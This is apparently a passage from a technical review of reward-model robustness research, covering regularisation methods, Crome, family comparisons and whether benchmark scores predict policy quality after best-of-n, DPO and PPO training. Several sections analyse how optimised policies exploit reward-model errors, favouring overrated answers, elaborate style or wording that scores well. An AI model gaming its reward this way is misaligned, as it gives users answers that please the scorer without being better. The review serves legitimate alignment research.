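| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 (20.7) | 85.2 → 67.0 (18.2) | 84.9 → 69.1 (15.8) |

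The penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy in Chat and Chat Hard, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original pairs. In Chat Hard, the drop shrinks by 7.9 points, of which about 4.2 come from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 3.6 from higher accuracy on the edited pairs. In Reasoning, the corresponding figures are 1.7 and 3.2 points. In Safety, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and edited pairs, possibly because HelpSteer2 contains no dedicated safety data.

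Adding paraphrases to the training data raised accuracy on the edited pairs by only 0.5 points in Chat Hard and 1.1 in Reasoning, so most of the benefit comes from the penalty rather than the additional text.

Oddly, in Chat Hard the penalty barely reduced the drop from paraphrasing itself, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, but it reduced the drop from all other edits from 17.1 to 8.9. Some paraphrases may blur the subtle fault that makes the rejected answer worse, and no training method could fix that. The study also lists a paraphrase drop for Reasoning, but its description of the edits excludes maths and code from paraphrasing, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

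The protection against other edits suggests that the model learned something broader than how to match Llama-written paraphrases. In the test that pastes the chosen answer above the prompt, the drop kept shrinking as the team raised α. Compressing the scores alone could not have shrunk the drop, because it leaves the rankings unchanged.

### Keeping the rewards in a batch centred on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace failures on unseen data to the sizes of the hidden states. If w is the scoring layer's list of weights and h the hidden state, the score is

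r = |w| · |h| · cos ψ

where |w| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. Bradley-Terry training always pushes for wider margins. The team found that |w| stays close to its initial value of 1, which means that the hidden states must do the widening. During training the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers grew, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. Their hypothesis is that widely dispersed lengths make the model overconfident on text unlike its training data.

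Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the loss for a batch of B pairs:

Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (sum of all 2B scores / 2B)²

Suppose a batch has two pairs, one scored 12 and 8 and the other 9 and 3. The average score is 8, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 8², or 64. Subtracting 8 from every score reduces the penalty to zero but doesn't change the margins, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

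Hong and colleagues' explanation of why this works has a gap. They say the penalty pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its own size, but the derivative of the formula gives every answer the same push, in proportion to the batch average. A pair scored 10 and −10 adds nothing to the penalty, since the two scores cancel out. Because batches are random, the penalty does discourage scoring both answers to a prompt very high or both very low. But it doesn't directly limit margins, so if it narrows the spread of hidden-state lengths, as the team's plots indicate, it must do so indirectly.

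This study has the most useful comparison of Llama and Qwen under a changed objective. The team first fine-tuned pretrained models from both families on the same conversations, then trained them on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by ArmoRM. They measured how closely each model's ranking of four new answers matched ArmoRM's using Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. One test used new prompts but took answers from the same language models as the training data. A harder test used new prompts and answers from different language models.

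| Base model | New prompts: plain → penalty | New prompts and writers: plain → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

The gains are small. A rise of 0.02 in τ means that one more answer pair in every hundred is in the right order.

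The plain models differ more than that. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen leads on answers from familiar writers but falls behind Llama on answers from new ones. The change of writers lowers Qwen's score by 0.118 and Llama's by 0.070. The order reverses even though the two models match in data, objective and approximate size. However, this comparison uses only one checkpoint from each family, and the labels come from a reward model that is itself built on Llama-3. At the smaller size, Qwen leads in both tests.

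Two other losses are relevant to the hypothesis. One pushes every chosen score above zero and every rejected score below it, which should increase the dispersion. As the hypothesis predicts, it did worse than the plain loss in all tests. The other divides the margin by the combined size of the two scores, so that size no longer counts. It did worst of all, so size seems to carry some useful information.

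The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Skywork 80K v0.2 pairs with three values of λ and tested the resulting models on RM-Bench. The last column shows how much each model favours elaborate answers, estimated with the same formula as before.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style bonus w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's released model) | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 | 0.60 |
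| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 | 0.38 |

A stronger penalty reduces the preference for elaborate answers by more than a third, yet the average barely changes. The first row is an imperfect baseline because Skywork trained that model with its own settings, but the other three rows all come from one team and show the same trend.

The first row also explains the odd RM-Bench result for Skywork v0.2. Hong's team measured 88.4 on Easy, compared with 70.5 in the table by Liu and colleagues, but the two sources nearly agree on Normal and Hard. This difference raises v0.2's average from 64.7 to about 70, close to v0.1's 71.8, so most of the apparent harm from cleaning the Skywork data disappears.

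### Crome: what should and should not change the score

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains reward models for both sensitivity and stability by adding two kinds of pairs to the training data.

For the causal pairs, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one quality that matters, such as factual accuracy. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the neutral pairs, the team attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so both should get the same score even if one is longer or better formatted. The developers don't have to list the surface features that a model might exploit.

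Causal pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a neutral pair with a score difference of d, the loss is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This term is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The total loss printed in the paper has an extra minus sign before this term, which would reward large differences, but the intention is clear from the text. The team kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence.

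All models in the next table were trained on UltraFeedback. RRM is an earlier method that adds training comparisons with answers that do not fit the question. A pairwise model takes both answers as input together instead of scoring each separately.

| Base model | Type | Standard | RRM | Crome | Crome's gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 6.3 |
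| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 16.9 |

Crome has the highest RewardBench score in every row. Safety rises from 69.3 to 84.1 for the larger Gemma model with Bradley-Terry and from 68.0 to 78.9 for Qwen. On Chat Hard, however, the larger Gemma model with Bradley-Terry and both Qwen models score higher with RRM than with Crome, the Qwen models by 1.0 and 3.1 points.

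To test edited text, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its description, because it was not yet public. Their pairwise model based on Gemma-2-9B-IT beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 edits. In another experiment, the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the new answers instead of Gemini. Average accuracy on the edited pairs was 60.0 with standard training, 64.7 with RRM and 67.9 with Crome. Their RewardBench scores were 80.6, 82.5 and 85.2, which leaves gaps of 20.6, 17.9 and 17.3 points. Crome beats RRM mostly because it is more accurate in general, and only slightly because it loses less accuracy when the text is edited.

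The team also tried other neutral pairs. For one kind, they rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style, then labeled the two as equal. Models trained on these pairs did best on reWordBench, while those trained with the unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Choosing by RewardBench score would therefore have selected the version that is less accurate on edited text.

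### Whether the benefit depends on the family

To show that a method suits Llama better than Qwen, a study needs at least four models, one trained with the method and one without it in each family. The study can then subtract the gain in one family from the gain in the other. If the models' scores vary independently from one training run to another, each with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of this difference is √(4s²), or 2s. If s is half a point, the gains would have to differ by about two points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

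The evidence on several methods is too incomplete for this calculation. Wu's team applied the paraphrase penalty to one Llama-3 model, and GRM's developers used Gemma, Mistral and Llama-3 but not Qwen. Crome's main comparison includes Qwen and Gemma but not Llama. Qwen gains 1.8 points more from Crome than the larger Gemma model does with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but 1.6 points less with a pairwise one. A real family effect should not change direction with the type of reward model. In the pairwise case, the gains of the two Gemma models also differ by ten points, far more than the difference between Qwen and the larger Gemma model.

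Hong's batch penalty is the only one of these regularisation methods with matched results for Llama and Qwen. Averaged over the three tests that use τ, the gain is 0.022 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.015 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.010 and 0.001 for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Llama benefits slightly more at both sizes, but the difference is at most half an answer pair in a hundred. Under the hypothesis about hidden states, Qwen should benefit more because it has more dispersion to remove. In Hong's plots, the hidden-state lengths run from about 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5-3B and only from about 91 to 93 for Llama-3.2-3B.

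The Llama and Qwen families appear to differ most in how much they gain from replacing Bradley-Terry with regression. In Ahrabian's experiments on HelpSteer2, the switch added 20.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. It added 14.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 12 for the smallest models in both families. But Llama-3-8B gained 23.4, so the two 8B Llama releases differ from each other by more than Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen2.5-7B. These are unstable single runs, but the most likely explanation is that some Llama checkpoints are hard to train with Bradley-Terry on a few thousand pairs, since the same objective worked well for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork's larger dataset.

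## Whether robustness scores predict results in use

A reward model that changes its ranking when someone rewords an answer does harm only if it leads to worse answers in use. Six research teams have trained or steered policies with several reward models and evaluated the results. Ordinary benchmark accuracy predicts those results well in best-of-n sampling but much less well in reinforcement learning, partly because the outcome there also depends on the policy.

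### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Both vary independently from answer to answer along bell curves with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and s for the error. The error in a randomly chosen answer averages zero. Best-of-n sampling keeps the answer with the highest total, which favours answers that the reward model overrates. If M is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the chosen answer has on average

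quality = M / √(1 + s²)

error = M · s² / √(1 + s²)

For 16 answers, M is about 1.77. With s = 0.5, the chosen answer has an average quality of 1.58 and an average error of 0.40. With s = 1, both are 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is error.

In this example, sampling more answers always helps. But a real reward model may give very high scores to a few kinds of bad answer, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Frick and colleagues observed this on coding problems, where many reward models eventually chose worse programs as the number of samples grew towards 32.

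Reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's errors more than best-of-n does, because it changes how often the language model writes each kind of answer instead of only choosing among the answers it already writes. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer that the language model gives once in 10,000 attempts, training can make that answer typical. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this but does not correct the reward model's score.

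Developers can also have a reward model rank a fixed set of answers and then train the policy on those rankings with DPO. The reward model doesn't score new answers during this training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Accuracy and best-of-n

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, the early Tulu checkpoint described above, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of the models' picks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain, and scores in its maths domain predicted results well in both maths and code.

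Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which helps explain the close match. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its scores.

The figure of 0.87 comes from models with a wide range of scores, so it is a weaker guide to the order of the leading ones. The test also used unedited prompts. It shows that accuracy on clean text carries over to choosing among clean answers, but it did not measure how a model would choose if users made typing errors.

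### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick's team tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict what people think of the policies trained with them. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users. Nine reward models then scored the answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one picked at random from its ranking became the rejected answer. The team trained a copy of the Llama model with DPO on each of the nine datasets and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes over six days in September 2024.

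The table gives each policy's Arena score and its reward model's average accuracy on PPE Correctness.

| Reward model | PPE Correctness | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
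| None (original Llama model) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so on the usual Arena scale the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

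Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. OffsetBias, which scored 89.0 on RewardBench, produced a better policy than Skywork's Gemma model, which scored 93.8. The team had picked popular models that did well on RewardBench, so the result concerns how high-scoring models rank against each other and does not show that a low score is an advantage.

Accuracy on individual human votes tracked the Arena results best, with a correlation reaching 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. LMArena plausibly explains this by noting that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. But there were only nine models, and treating them as independent cases gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. The team also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks better than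 it would in a repeat. For average accuracy on PPE Correctness, the table gives a correlation of about 0.6, with an interval that includes zero.

A reward model can also rank chatbots well without ranking individual answers well. On hard prompts, Skywork's Gemma model put 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as human voters did (rank correlation 0.95), the closest match of any dedicated reward model in the test. But it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest share of all, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random errors from a ranking of chatbots, but DPO trains on the reward model's individual choices, including the wrong ones.

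None of the nine reward models is built on Qwen, so the experiment cannot compare the Llama and Qwen families. Sharing a base model with the policy was neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Skywork's Llama model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy but brought no gain, while InternLM2-7B, which belongs to another family, brought a clear one.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

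The base model mattered much more when Malik's team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on knowledge, reasoning and other skills, using nine tests in all. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

Reward models that matched the policy and scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to roughly the level of the DPO version. Only very low scores predicted poor results.

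Reward models that did not match the policy did much worse. Performance dropped when the reward model had learned only from Skywork's pairs while the policy trained on prompts from the Tulu mix, and it dropped most when the reward model started from a different checkpoint than the policy. Several models with top RewardBench 2 scores failed to improve the policy, and weakening the penalty for drift did not close the gap. In best-of-16 sampling, however, higher benchmark scores still went with better results.

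The mismatched checkpoints included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares a pretrained model with Tulu 3 8B SFT. Choosing a Llama reward model for a Llama policy therefore does not guarantee a match, because their post-training may differ. Selecting by RewardBench 2 score would also have led to the wrong choice here, because the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward models score higher than the better-matched Tulu ones.

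Malik's team included only reward models with the policy's tokeniser, since mixing tokenisers complicates PPO, and this excluded Qwen. If a difference in post-training can do so much harm within one model family, a Llama reward model might be an even worse match for a Qwen policy, but the team did not test this.

Hong and colleagues did train across families, using reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares its answers with a reference model's, rose from 2.6% to between 8% and 9%. However, a policy that starts so low is easy to improve, and the team did not also train it with a Qwen reward model built on the same data, so the effect of the mismatch is unknown.

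Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model. Someone training a Qwen policy with PPO would initialize the reward model from that policy's own checkpoint and train it on a strong preference dataset whose prompts resemble those used in PPO. For best-of-n, a released Llama-3 or Qwen reward model is a reasonable choice if it is accurate on the task.

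### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a reward model's accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. The policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks those answers correctly.

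The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both models rank the answers in the same order, but the reward variance is about 0.00007 with the first and 0.107 with the second.

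Razin's team prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. In the example, the second variance is 1,600 times the first, so this minimum is about 12 times as long with the first reward model. The result holds for any measure of reward, including the true quality that the reward model is supposed to represent.

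Rescaling the scores doesn't remove the problem, because a reward model may separate answers that the policy almost never writes while barely separating the likely ones. For the same reason, one reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another. The team prove that each of two reward models can train a different set of policies faster than the other does. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an almost wholly inaccurate one. Both proofs use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

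To test the theory on real language models, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth and trained reward models to imitate them. They varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and took the rest from other language models in UltraFeedback. They also made a version of ArmoRM that ranks answers the same way but gives them scores that are closer together.

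| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only half a dozen reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate but to raise the true score slowly,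 so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the imitations, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy began to exploit their errors. Reward models trained on few of the policy's own answers were especially prone to this, although they did well on UltraFeedback. A standard benchmark has the same weakness because its answers come from other language models. This may also partly explain why mismatched reward models failed in Malik's PPO runs.

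High variance in a reward model's scores does not show that the model is robust. If wording affects the score independently of quality, it adds variance, and the policy learns to choose wording that scores well. Razin's team trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four released reward models. The reward model built on Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training, but it was inaccurate, so the true score did not rise to match. The best of the four reward models differed from policy to policy.

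### Policies trained with regularised reward models

Wu and colleagues compared their paraphrase-regularised reward model with a standard one trained from the same Llama-3 checkpoint and ratings. The checkpoint also served as the policy, so neither reward model was more closely related to the policy than the other. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. In another, the team fine-tuned the policy on the answers that each reward model had picked. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the results, and the regularised model won up to 59% of comparisons.

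This is the most direct evidence that stability under rewording helps in use, because the two reward models differ only in the penalty and the paraphrases it needs. A developer relying on RewardBench would have picked the model without the penalty, since the penalty lowers accuracy on unedited pairs.

The judge also wrote the paraphrases used for training, so its biases may have affected both the reward model and the verdict. Language models tend to rate longer answers higher, so the team checked the results using only pairs of almost equal length. The win rates were then 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts and 52% for fine-tuning. With 100 to 250 comparisons behind each figure, the margin of error is 6 to 10 points. Best-of-64 therefore probably benefits, but the fine-tuning result could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out the model that Wu's team had trained on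 paraphrases as ordinary data, so the benefit might come partly from the extra text.

Hong's team tested how their batch penalty affected policies in two experiments. In the first, they used Qwen2.5-3B reward models to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy and ArmoRM to supply the reference score. The reference score stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain reward model, but kept rising with the one trained with the penalty. The reward models had learned from ArmoRM's labels, so the result shows the penalty helped the policy follow ArmoRM for longer, but people might judge the answers differently.

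The second experiment is the one that used Llama reward models to train a Qwen policy.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Average length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 100% |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 8.4% | 97% |
| Trained with the regularised reward model | 9.0% | 60% |

The 7% gain in win rate that the paper reports is relative. The absolute gain is 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance on a test with 805 prompts. The shorter answers are a much clearer effect, and they fit the regularised model's weaker preference for elaborate answers on RM-Bench. But the plain model is again Skywork's own release, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

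### The −0.881 correlation

*Reward Auditor* reports the only direct test of whether a perturbation score predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning. The team chose five reward models that their audit of RM-Bench chat had rated low-risk and five it had rated high-risk. With each reward model, they used PPO to train two policies from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, one on clean prompts and the other on prompts with added noise, such as stray usernames and typing errors. They also steered the second policy towards answers with style changes like those in the audit. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. Across the ten reward models, the rank correlation between the risk score and the win rate of the policy trained on noisy prompts was −0.881.

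Comparing two policies trained with the same reward model is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the noise, but the win rate does not measure how good either policy is. Two equally bad policies would split the wins evenly, which would count as a success.

Choosing five low-risk and five high-risk models inflates the correlation. If every high-risk model did worse than every low-risk one, but the risk score was unrelated to the order within each group, the rank correlation would still average −0.76 and would reach about −0.88 one time in ten. The result is therefore good evidence that the audit separates very fragile models from very stable ones, but weak evidence that it can rank models in between. If the ten were the extremes of the 26 audited models, the range formula used earlier for RewardBench estimates the correlation across all 26 at about −0.78.

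Ten models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about −0.56 to −0.97. The risk score may also be a proxy for model size. Three of the four most stable models in the audit have 27 or 34 billion parameters, while most of the least stable have 7 or 8 billion. If the ten models follow that pattern, larger reward models may have been less affected by noisy training.

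The training and the audit both use RM-Bench chat, and the noise during training consists of the same kinds of edit that produced the risk scores. The test therefore shows that a reward model's weakness to these edits also appears when a policy trains on them, but not that the score predicts results with other kinds of noise or with clean prompts.

GPT-5's judgments are a smaller concern. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to five points, but random errors usually weaken a correlation. A consistent bias would be more serious. The team told GPT-5 to ignore style, length and language, but earlier results for Qwen2.5-72B show that such instructions do not always work.

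All 20 policies start from one Llama-3 checkpoint. The match between reward model and policy mattered a lot in Malik's experiments, so the correlation could be quite different for a Qwen policy.

### Which kind of robustness each test supports

Only the experiments by Wu et al. and in *Reward Auditor* link a reward model's stability under rewording to the quality of a policy. Those by Wu et al. support a benefit on ordinary prompts, mainly in best-of-n sampling, while those in *Reward Auditor* support one when the training contains the noise.

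The shorter answers in Hong's study are relevant to whether a reward model can judge content separately from style. They suggest that a policy learns its reward model's preference for elaborate answers, although the win rates do not show that the shorter answers were better.

The tests by Frick, Malik and Razin concern robustness under optimisation. None of them edited the text being scored, so they cannot show whether a reward model whose scores hold up against typing errors trains a better policy. A perturbation score also omits how well the reward model suits the policy and how far apart it scores that policy's answers, both of which affected their results.
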